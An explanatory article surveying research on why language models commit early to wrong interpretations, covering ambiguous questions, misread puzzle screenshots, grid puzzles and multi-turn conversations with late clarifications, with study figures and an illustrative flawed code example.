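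The problem also occurs outside artificial prompts. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) evaluated three widely used models on questions that real users had asked chatbots. Defaulting to an American perspective was one of the four most frequent failures, and giving the models web search did not consistently improve their answers. A search can't correct the country if the model has already put the wrong one in the query. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report from Canada that accountants had to correct AI-generated tax advice applying American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

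### From Dallas to Austin

These studies record which place a model assumed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an assumption affects the steps that follow, using an experiment inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. The model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. This requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, but the model writes only "Austin".

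The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each correspond roughly to a recognisable idea, and traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues checked that the model was using the Texas step by replacing it with a different place without changing the prompt. The answer changed to match the new place. For California, the matching capital is Sacramento.

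The step from state to capital works on whatever state it receives. The same process that turns Texas into Austin turns California into Sacramento, so a model that has assumed the wrong place can reach a wrong answer without making a second mistake. When California was substituted for Texas, the answer was consistent with California even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas".

The experiment is weaker evidence about how a model comes to assume a wrong place, because hardly anyone would read "Dallas" as ambiguous here and the researchers inserted the wrong state themselves. The edit may also be strong enough to override signals that would correct an ordinary misreading. And one traced prompt can't establish that the model handles other questions the same way. With a question like "What is the emergency number?", it might represent several countries at once and settle on one only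 as it writes. Researchers could look for this by tracing that question and checking whether features for more than one country are active before the answer.

### Whether models notice a second reading

Most research on noticing ambiguity uses sentences with two meanings rather than questions that leave out the place. Sentences with two meanings should be easier, because "Amazon" is usually either a company or a river, whereas an unstated country could be any of dozens.

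In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out the different readings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted only 32% of its answers, compared with 90% of those written by linguists.

*Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) tested whether reasoning helps models resolve ambiguous descriptions. Its sentences describe someone by a role that different people hold over time, such as "the pope", and mention an earlier date, so the description could refer to whoever held the role then or whoever holds it now. The prompt supplied every fact needed to rule out one reading. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it was right in every case where the earlier holder was meant but in only 20% of cases where the present holder was meant. Reasoning step by step raised its accuracy on the present-holder cases to 67%.

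In some of the remaining errors, the model listed two readings but judged one by the requirements of the other. One sentence said that in November 2001 the birthplace of the head of a Prague district was Třebíč. The present head was born there, so the sentence is true if it refers to her. GPT-4 rejected this reading because she did not hold the office in 2001, but that would matter only under the other reading, in which the sentence refers to the person who held the office then.

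A larger study of Chinese sentences found similar problems in newer models. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from the Gemma and Qwen families whether each of 5,712 sentences was ambiguous. The best model was right 62.7% of the time. Since 3,298 of the sentences are unambiguous, a model that always answered "no" would have scored 57.7%. Step-by-step reasoning improved the balance between "yes" and "no" answers in most models, but detecting ambiguity remained difficult.

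Mo and colleagues read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and found that the model often missed the second reading. In other cases it identified both readings and then discarded one. For example, one Chinese phrase can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery". The model listed both meanings but concluded that the phrase was unambiguous because it judged the first to be more common.

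Asking a model directly may not show how it handles ambiguity in practice, so Mo and colleagues also had models translate each sentence into English 50 times. One phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the first meaning in 40% of its translations and the second in 42%. After tuning, it gave the first every time, while the tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the second every time.

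The two models chose opposite meanings, and neither varied its answer in 50 attempts. Choosing the most likely meaning each time can be sensible, since a user who wants a translation wants only one. But anyone who tries to detect an ambiguity by asking the same model repeatedly would miss it here, and might mistake the model's consistent answers for confidence in a fact.

Stronger models do better, but they have not solved the problem. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one, a speaker announces a long backstory and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer must give both meanings to get full marks. The question asks only what the listener is implying, so the model has to notice the ambiguity without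 a warning.

Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available marks, but that score covers many skills besides handling ambiguity. Foster and colleagues report that even the strongest models still struggled with ambiguity and misleading assumptions.

The two models without later training that were tested on LALA scored below 3%, while tuned versions from the same families scored between 30% and 49%. In the Chinese study, untuned models preserved more of the ambiguity than tuned ones. The results may differ because LALA scores a model on explaining two readings in one answer, while the translation test scores it on producing different readings in different answers. An untuned model may vary between readings without being able to describe them, while a tuned model may be able to describe them when a question calls for it but settle on one when it has a task to do. This tendency to settle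 on one reading is what matters for someone who asks about unemployment insurance.

### Asking, covering several places, or stating the assumption

A model that notices the missing place can reasonably ask for it, give an answer for each likely place, or answer for one place and say which. Wang and Suresh recommend asking, or at least warning that the rules vary, whenever the answer depends strongly on the country. They acknowledge that frequent questions slow a conversation and may burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

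Whether a question is worth the trouble depends on how likely and how harmful a mistake would be. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest country, $L$ the harm done by an answer for the wrong one, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the alternative is to answer silently for the likeliest country, the model should ask when

$$(1-p) \times L > c$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and asking causes 1 unit of harm. If a wrong answer causes 5 units, the expected harm of answering is 0.5, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer could make the user miss the deadline for a legal claim, causing 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 5 and the model should ask. But a model that has ignored every other country in effect sets $p$ to 1. By that estimate the expected harm is zero, so the model never asks, however high the stakes.

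Stating the assumption adds a few words, and it works if the user notices that the country is wrong. If 80% of users would notice in time, the expected harm in the legal example falls from 5 units to 1, which is about the same as the burden of asking. But the users most at risk may be the least likely to notice. A recent immigrant, for example, may not realise that an agency named in the answer belongs to another country. Wang and Suresh advise putting the assumed country at the start of the response, where people are more likely to see it.

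Giving the answer for several places works well when each answer is short. In an emergency, "112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico" is better than asking which country the user is in, because the user can act on it at once. This approach works badly for tax rules, because the user would have to read through several systems to find the right one. There could be many to read, since the places that Mor-Lan and colleagues cover include 20 where Spanish is spoken.

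A model that asks for clarification should ask a question whose possible replies lead to different answers. If a question about the drinking age could only refer to Indonesia or the United States, the model has no reason to ask which, because the drinking age is 21 in both. For the minimum wage, asking which country may not be enough, because the rate varies between American states. Asking before it answers also means the model doesn't have to withdraw an answer later, when the text it has already written biases it toward the wrong country.

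It is harder to tell from these studies how often models ask which country is meant. Wang and Suresh's labels don't separate clarifying questions from other answers that avoid choosing a country. Wang and Suresh also haven't tested their recommendations on users, so it isn't known whether people notice when an answer states a country.

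## Misread screens and images

A picture often contains everything a model needs to interpret it, and the model can look at it again, so misreadings ought to be easier to correct than with a question about unemployment insurance, which may not name the country it refers to. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TuringSpace* with 125 interactive puzzles in the style of CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from bots.

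In each puzzle, the model gets a screenshot with an instruction, then clicks or drags with the mouse. It sees a new screenshot after each action and can take up to 50 steps before clicking a button marked Verify. The puzzles include turning the tiles of a cut-up photograph the right way up and predicting where a falling block will land. There is no time limit. All the clues appear on the screen, although in some puzzles the model has to step through the frames of a clip to find them.

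Three members of the team who hadn't built or reviewed the puzzles solved 94.1% of them. The best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 65.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 57.9%. These runs used medium reasoning effort. On one version of each puzzle, Astra reached 83.2% at its highest effort setting.

### A ball on top of a cylinder

One puzzle shows toys on a checkerboard floor, and the player must tap the three directly behind a red cylinder. Those three are an orange cone, a green cube and a blue cube. A purple ball rests on top of the cylinder.

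Qwen3.8-Max, a very large model that anyone can download, considers the correct reading early on. It works out that if the ball is on top, the answer is the cone and the two cubes. It then compares the scene with what it calls a typical generator of such puzzles. It writes that it has seen this style of CAPTCHA before, always with the toys on the floor, and concludes that the ball must be on the floor behind the cylinder.

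But that would put four toys behind the cylinder, not the three specified in the instruction. The model identifies the mismatch, returns to its idea that the ball is on top and writes "Yes! That resolves count!" It then repeats that toys aren't stacked in these puzzles and concludes again that the ball is on the floor. It taps the ball, the cone and the green cube but not the blue cube, and fails.

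The model chose the wrong reading before its first click. The number in the instruction was good evidence against that reading, but the model gave more weight to a rule that was not on the screen.

### What happens to the first belief

Ding and colleagues looked for this kind of error in 293 failed attempts by Qwen3.8-Max, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3. They chose these models partly because they could read the models' full reasoning. They cut each transcript into numbered segments and gave it to Claude Opus 5.5, together with the correct solution and an earlier diagnosis of the failure. Claude had to identify the one wrong belief that decided the outcome and the segment where it first appeared. A researcher checked 50 of the labelled attempts and agreed with Claude's label in 92% of them.

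In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. By then the model had written only 18% of its reasoning in the median attempt, so Ding and colleagues conclude that more than four fifths of the reasoning builds on a wrong belief. But some of the reasoning that follows the belief questions it. The model questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts, if any mention of the correct alternative counts as questioning.

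The model gave up the belief in only 7.5% of attempts and ended with the correct one in 6.5%. In almost all of that 6.5%, the model saw its error only after the screen showed that the puzzle was lost. For example, Kimi K3 waited because it thought a robot vacuum cleaner would move right once more before bouncing off a wall. It worked out what had gone wrong after a banner showed that the robot had swallowed a toy.

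In 58 attempts, the model worked out the correct solution, or most of it, and supported it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of these, it went back to its first belief. In the puzzle about the falling block, a model calculated the right landing place and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted its first choice because it wasn't sure how far the block would fall.

These numbers come only from failures, which makes self-correction look rarer than it is. A model that misreads the screen and corrects itself in time will often solve the puzzle, and the attempt then drops out of the sample. Suppose a model misreads 100 puzzles, corrects itself on 50 and solves those. It has corrected half of its misreadings, but the 50 remaining failures contain no corrections. So we can't use the 6.5% to estimate how often these models recover from a misreading, or the 36 out of 58 to estimate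 how often they abandon a correct solution.

Ding and colleagues also describe how models support the wrong belief. In 74% of the failures, the model reported seeing something that wasn't there. In a maze puzzle, Qwen3.8-Max reported an open passage from a runner to the middle gem, although an unbroken wall separated them. After looking at a new screenshot, it again reported "a continuous light from the top corridor to the gem". In 66% of the failures, the model relied on an invented rule about how such puzzles work, like the one about stacking. In 55%, it submitted an answer it was unsure of to try to get feedback or a second chance. Nothing on the screen indicated that a second chance was available, and the program checks each attempt only once.

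Ding and colleagues interpret this as a model using long reasoning to defend its belief instead of checking it. Of the 36 attempts in which a model rejected a correct solution, 86% contained at least one invented observation, compared with 55% of the 31 attempts in which it never questioned the belief. The share also rose from 58% in the shortest quarter of attempts to 85% in the longest. But a single invented observation was enough for an attempt to count, and a longer transcript has more room for one. An attempt in which a model goes back and forth between two answers is also likely to be long.

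The most common kind of invented observation was a second look that repeated the first misreading, so "defending" may also be the wrong word. Someone who misjudges a distance may well misjudge it again a minute later without trying to defend the first estimate.

Misreading was also the most common problem in the three strongest models. Ding and colleagues attribute 57.1% of 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to misread screenshots, most often because the model misjudged depth. Misreadings still accounted for 85 of 129 failures in the two kinds of puzzle that show a new screenshot after every action. In one of these failures, a model straightened a crooked photo, checked it and submitted it 3 degrees off. But these shares depend on judgement. If a model gave no reasoning and its answer matched a flat reading of the picture, the failure counted as misjudged depth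 under the labelling rules.

### Whether the picture still supports the right answer

A second look can't help if the model lost the relevant detail while processing the image, but the detail may still be there, unused. Ding and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 55,000 solved puzzles without changing its image encoder. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, even though it wrote no reasoning. Unless the whole gain came from practice with the same types of puzzle, the encoded images must have contained useful information that the model hadn't been using. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain the gain, because the model also improved by 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms.

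Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, looked for visual evidence that models leave unused when they answer questions about pictures. They cut the model's reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and scored every answer option at each point. They count a model as committed to a wrong answer from the first of these points at which that answer ranks first and stays first until the end. They call the commitment premature if it happens by the midpoint. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, 33.8% of errors on multiple-choice questions involved premature commitment, averaged over five sets of questions.

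Ranking first is a weak form of commitment, because an answer can do so by a tiny margin. On average, the correct option led by 0.285 to 0.268 before the reasoning began, and the wrong one led by 0.285 to 0.266 a quarter of the way through. The gaps on individual questions may have been much wider. Pan and colleagues applied the test only to wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the model settles on correct answers just as early.

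To measure what the picture contributed, they replaced it with a blank image, a blurred one and an unrelated one, while keeping the question and the reasoning. The support that the real picture gives an option $o$ is then

$$V(o) = P(o \mid \text{real picture}) - \text{average } P(o \mid \text{replacement picture})$$

At the end of the reasoning, this support was 0.074 for the correct option and 0.015 for the wrong one, but the model still ranked the wrong one first. In a similar measurement on the network's internal activations, the picture favoured the correct option in 61.3% of errors. In the remaining errors, there was no sign that the model had better visual evidence for the right answer.

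Pan and colleagues use this evidence to correct the final answer without changing the reasoning. Their method adjusts attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more or less weight to different parts of its input. As the model writes its answer, the method takes 60% of the attention on the model's preferred option and the last piece of its reasoning, up to a fifth of the model's total attention, and moves it to the quarter of the image that seems most relevant to the question. In one example, a plant is to the left of some bricks in the picture, but the question is about the view of a person sitting in the scene. The model's reasoning keeps returning to "left" and leads it to the wrong option. Once the method moves attention to the plant, the bricks and the person, the model gives the right answer.

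Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the method corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and turned 1.4% to 3.4% of right answers wrong. In one comparison, the full method gained 3.2 points, while moving the attention to random parts of the image gained 0.4, no more than having the model answer again. So in some cases the written reasoning seems to have outweighed evidence the model still had. But more than four fifths of the errors remained, and the method can't help if the picture is ambiguous or the mistake isn't about what the picture shows.

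### How often an early misreading causes the failure

A misreading causes a failure only if the model would have succeeded without it. Finding a misreading in a failed transcript doesn't establish this, because the model might have failed anyway or might make the same mistake just as often when it succeeds. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors cause failures by planting them. Its puzzles are grids drawn in text characters, so the model has to work out a two-dimensional layout from a line of text.

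GPT-5-mini labeled DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning on 750 puzzles, 455 of which DeepSeek failed. The reasoning counted as a premature commitment if DeepSeek adopted a provably wrong arrangement and kept it for at least three steps. This category is broader than misreading because it includes wrong moves on a correctly read grid. Premature commitment appeared in 32% of the failures.

In the experiment, the model was given the start of a puzzle solution and continued from there. In one condition, the start was roughly the first 15% of a correct solution. In another, the start went wrong at the first move. Three other conditions each contained a different kind of error: repeated attempts at the same moves, a board that didn't match the moves listed, or a move that broke the rules. Each condition was run on 300 Bridges puzzles, in which the player connects numbered islands, and 300 Undead puzzles,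 in which the player places monsters to match clues about which ones are visible through mirrors.

| Error | Share of failed attempts | Effect on Bridges (points) | Effect on Undead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reasoning | 33% | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| Premature commitment | 32% | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Board doesn't match moves | 18% | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Broken rule | 4% | −10.6 | −11.3 |

Repeated reasoning was as common as premature commitment, but its effects were small enough to be due to chance, and so was the 7.8-point drop on Bridges. Rule-breaking was rare but harmful. It was about as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, so even comparing failures with successes would not have revealed its effect.

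A wrong start can cause the model to fail, but the model often recovers. On easy Bridges puzzles, it did as well with a wrong start as with a correct one. On medium puzzles, its accuracy fell from 82% with a correct start to 43% with a wrong one.

The Undead results allow a rough estimate of how many failures premature commitment explains. The model failed 55.3% of the puzzles after a correct start and 66.7% after a wrong one, so about 17% of the failures after a wrong start were due to that start. Premature commitment appeared in 37% of the failed Undead attempts that GPT-5-mini labelled. If those commitments did as much harm as the planted ones, their share of all failures was

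$$0.37 \times \frac{11.3}{66.7} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6%. The true share could be higher, because the model sometimes commits too early even after a correct start, which makes the measured effect smaller. But 6% is a long way from the 37% that a count of transcripts would suggest.

Another approach is to compare failures with successes. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the small model Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks. A language model translates each step of the reasoning into a standard form. A program then tracks what the reasoning has established and checks whether each new result follows. A misread clue could produce a result that doesn't follow, but so could a faulty inference from a correctly read clue.

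Transcripts with such a result had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer rather than a right one, compared with transcripts of the same length on the same task. Most wrong answers, but few right ones, also depended on such a result. This dependence is better evidence that the result caused the error than its presence in the transcript, though the model might have gone wrong some other way without it.

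ARBOR's results also show that studying failures alone can be misleading. Depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of failed attempts contained a complete correct solution. The model then kept searching or checking, and most of these attempts ended in a wrong answer or ran out of space. This resembles the TuringSpace models that worked out the solution and then went back to their first belief. But Li and colleagues found that models usually also kept going after finding the solution in attempts that succeeded. Transcripts with this behaviour had only 0.08 times the odds of a wrong answer compared with those without it, since a model that has found the solution usually ends up giving it.

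The most direct way to test whether misreading causes failures is to make the puzzle easier to read. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the same grids as lists of numbers, which split into tokens more evenly from row to row. On Bridges, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 58.0% to 95.3% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 74.0% to 91.3%, so most of their failures depended on how the grid was written. On Undead, the same change lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 26 points, so the share of failures due to misreading must vary by kind of puzzle.

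On 50 hard Bridges puzzles, DeepSeek solved 40% without tools, but only 26% when it had to make its moves through a tool and could ask to see the current board. Its accuracy rose to 42% when another tool listed how many bridges each island still needed. The board already contained that information, but the model had to work it out from the drawing each time.

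## Conversations in which the clarification comes late

Someone who asks about daylight in Perth may not mention Scotland until two messages later. The model then has what it needs to give the right answer, but it has already replied as if the user meant Australia.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when information arrives gradually. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests, such as requests for a Python function or a database query, and split each into pieces. Another model plays the user and reveals at most one new piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay needs to stockpile 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A model that answers before it receives the piece about melting will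 answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4% to 68.1% on code and from 97.3% to 43.8% on database queries. When the models got all the pieces in one list, they lost only about 5%, so the rewording caused little of the drop. Scores fell in the conversations even though the models could try again after a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

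### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and scored it from 0 to 100. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = P_{90}(S) \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but use it much less reliably.

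This result comes partly from the way aptitude and unreliability are measured. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, scored 100 and 0. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten and one that succeeds in two both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A large fall in the chance of success can therefore leave aptitude unchanged. Still, a model that succeeds twice in ten tries can evidently do the task. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the models keep their ability, and attributes the failure to the interaction, in which the model understands the request differently from what the user meant.

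Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to its lowest value didn't restore reliability in the conversations. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with complete instructions but stayed at about 30 in the conversations. Laban and colleagues explain that a one-word difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

### Early answers

On the code and maths tasks, models that first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, and those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model that answers early has to fill in missing details with assumptions, which later conflict with what the user says. But some instructions may both invite early answers and be harder, which could also contribute to the difference. A correct answer also ends the conversation,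 so if they measured lateness against the messages actually exchanged, a first attempt that succeeded would automatically count as late.

Answer length is more direct evidence that models build on their earlier attempts. On three of the four tasks where Laban and colleagues measured length, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the complete instruction, and later attempts got longer. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions.

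The effect of late clarification depends on the task. When two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores barely changed. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas in a question about snowballs, learning late that they melt changes the whole answer.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Performance again fell when the instructions came in pieces, but the size of the drop depended on the task and the model. The models that did best with complete instructions did not necessarily do best when the instructions were split up.

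### Corrections that leave the old reading in place

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the user explicitly settles an ambiguity but the model's answer still reflects its first reading. Suppose a user asks for help polishing a memo for tomorrow's review. The model assumes the review is a board meeting and writes confident, strategic prose. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem about a failed rollout. The model adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still downplays it.

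By Bayes' rule, a clarification that rules out the board-meeting reading should reduce its probability to about zero. Lin and colleagues can't observe this probability directly, so they look for "old-hypothesis contamination", meaning wording, content or structure in the final answer that fits only the rejected reading.

They generated 290 short tasks in writing, planning and coding and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are older than Google's current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, including its own, so the results need checking by people or by other models. In the first experiment, the models received equivalent information in three arrangements:

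| Arrangement | Gemini 2.5 Pro, success | Gemini 2.5 Flash, success |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Pro scored 7.2 points lower and Flash 9.7 points lower when the ambiguous request came before the clarification than when it came after. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an ordinary effect of position in the text. However, a general preference for recent text should have helped the models when the clarification came last.

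They then compared how often the models acknowledged a correction with how often they acted on it. In coding, the models acknowledged it in 93.5% of cases and changed their answer accordingly in 86.4%. In writing, they acknowledged it in 84.0% and revised in 94.3%, so a model can also follow a correction without mentioning it. Across all the tasks, Flash revised slightly more often than it acknowledged, and Pro revised slightly less often than it acknowledged.

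When the ambiguous request came first, coding also had the lowest success rate (24.4%, compared with 69.3% in writing) and the highest contamination score (0.256, compared with 0.125). Lin and colleagues attribute this to the structure of programs, in which an early assumption can affect every later part. Some of the difference in success may be because the coding tasks were harder.

### A program organised around the wrong field

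An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for a function that removes duplicate customers from a list. The model assumes that duplicates are records with the same email address and organises the program around that field:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    by_email = {}
    for c in customers:
        by_email[c["email"]] = c
    return list(by_email.values())
```

The user then explains that two records are duplicates if the name and phone number match, whatever the email address. The model agrees and adds a function, `same_person`, that compares names and phone numbers:

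```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    by_email = {}
    for c in customers:
        old = by_email.get(c["email"])
        if old and same_person(old, c):
            continue
        by_email[c["email"]] = c
    return list(by_email.values())
```

This version contains the comparison the user asked for, but it still stores customers by email address and compares two records only if they share one. If the list contains Ana twice, with home and work email addresses, followed by Ben and Carla, who share an address, the program never compares Ana's two records and keeps both. It does compare Carla's record with Ben's and identifies them as different people, but it then overwrites Ben's record with Carla's. It returns the right number of records, three, but two are Ana's and the third is Carla's.

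The program needs to file each record by name and phone number together, without using the email address at all. That version is as short as the original. A model that treats the clarification as an extra condition won't find this version, because the mistake is in the lines the model leaves unchanged. The patched program is also longer than necessary, like the correct but overlong programs in Laban and colleagues' conversations.

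### Summaries, reasoning and starting again

Lin and colleagues tried several ways to help the models keep track of what the user had settled. The contamination score is 0 if the judge finds no trace of the old reading.

| Method | Success | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no aid | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Summary of the conversation | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
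| Written record of the current task | 44.6% | 0.295 |

Summaries improved success by 5.5 points but also increased contamination. When Lin and colleagues examined summaries separately, 62.5% presented an open question as settled. If a user writes "review" and the summary has "board review", a model given only the summary can't detect that "board" was a guess. But only 5.0% of the summaries were contaminated by the wrong reading, so most of those that settled a question early were not contaminated.

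Step-by-step reasoning hardly changed either figure. In a separate analysis, the model adopted the wrong reading in its written reasoning in only 7.5% of cases, and the wrong reading affected none of the final answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may distract the model or lead it to overanalyse.

The models also did badly when told to consider several readings at once. Pro's success rose from 4.7% with one reading to 19.1% with five, but Flash's fell from 22.6% to 5.0%. Contamination averaged 1.029, far higher than under any other method, though some of that may come from answers that list the rejected reading among the possibilities. Weighing several readings is sound in probability theory, but it helps only if the model drops a reading once the user has ruled it out.

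The measured contamination explains only part of the failures. Without any aid, the models failed 56.8% of the time, but only 1.2% of answers had a contamination score of 2 or more. If the judge gave whole-number scores, the average score of 0.177 means that at most 17.7% of answers showed any trace of the old reading, so at least 39% of all answers failed without showing any. Either the judge missed structural faults like the email field, or most failures had another cause.

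The most direct test of the explanation is a method Lin and colleagues call rollback. After the clarification, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The percentages would fit groups of 40 trials, which would make the gain only four successes. Nearly three quarters of the answers still failed, so the tasks were still difficult without the old reading.

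In another small comparison, a model that answered directly adopted a wrong reading in 40.0% of cases. The rate fell to 27.3% when the model listed its assumptions first. It fell to zero when the model asked the user before answering, but some contamination remained. The contamination disappeared when the model resolved the ambiguity first and then wrote a new answer from the clarified request.

### Telling a model to commit, or to wait

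If early commitment causes these failures, an instruction to commit should make them worse. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested this on an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B that searched for documents to answer questions. After its third step, they told it to choose a strategy and added, "Do not change strategies or start over". Other runs received a bland message with the same number of tokens, or no message. The agent answered each of 100 questions ten times under each condition.

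| Text added after step 3 | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The variation is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the average. It was 28% lower with the instruction to commit than with the filler, so the wording had an effect beyond adding text. It was 15% lower than with no added text, but that difference could be chance after Mehta and Datta correct for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve.

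The instruction made the agent's behaviour more uniform, whether it was right or wrong. The agent consistently got four questions wrong without the instruction and still got them wrong with it. Mehta and Datta never gave the agent evidence against its chosen strategy, so they can't tell whether commitment would have made it reject a correction. They nevertheless advise against using the instruction in practice, because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation.

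Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, tested the effect of waiting. Their benchmark, MINT, splits 1,035 medical cases into pieces. In one arrangement, the model sees the question and the answer options at the start and can answer whenever it thinks it has enough information, then change its mind later. In the other, it doesn't see the question until all the information has arrived. These are the results for four of the 11 models on the largest set of cases:

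| Model | Whole case at once | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% |

The question-first figures exclude cases that the model never answered, which made up 21.7% of question-first cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6. First answers rest on less information, so they would be less accurate even if the model didn't commit to them. The final answers are therefore a better test of whether answering early does lasting harm, and Fang and colleagues describe early answering as the main cause of poor results in these conversations. GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was almost the same as if it had waited, whereas that of Med42-v2-70B, a model trained for medicine,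 was 10.7 points lower.

The strongest models in the study were quite good at revising. GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong in 23.5% of cases, but the model corrected about 85% of these mistakes (20.0% of all cases). It changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen2.5-3B corrected about 15% of its mistakes and more often changed right answers to wrong ones.

Laban and colleagues' conclusion that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn is too strong for these results. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. A model can easily replace a diagnosis chosen from a list, but when it revises a program, it can carry over many earlier choices without rechecking them.

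A model told to wait may still answer early. Med42-v2-70B answered 99.9% of cases before it had seen any clinical information. In ten-part cases, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on seeing the laboratory results 75.0% of the time when they came near the start, 13.9% when they came in the middle and 8.3% when they came at the end. Fang and colleagues call the laboratory results a lure. Part of the difference arises because the model had often answered before the later results arrived. It may also be reasonable to answer once a decisive test result is in.

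### Forgetting and failing to revise

A model has forgotten a clarification if the clarification no longer affects its answer. It has failed to revise if both the clarification and the old reading affect its answer. Repeating the clarification should fix forgetting, and deleting what the model wrote under the old reading should fix a failure to revise.

Laban and colleagues added a final message that restated everything the user had said. On four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% without this recap and 76.6% with it. When it received the same pieces together in a new conversation, it scored 90.9%. The recap recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 points lost, though some of that gain could come from having another attempt. The other 14.3 points are hard to attribute to forgetting, because the last message contained all the information. The new conversation lacked the earlier exchange, including the model's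 own attempts. Restating the earlier pieces in every message raised the score only to 65.3%.

Models also seem to neglect some of what they have read. In one task, they wrote summaries of documents that arrived over eight messages. In the last summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the eighth message, compared with 8% each for the second and third. This looks more like forgetting, since later documents don't contradict earlier ones.

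Li and colleagues replayed completed conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" before the model wrote its final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter context might have caused the improvement, so in a subset of 264 conversations they also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In that subset, the average score rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the long ones, which suggests that the replies' content mattered more than their length.

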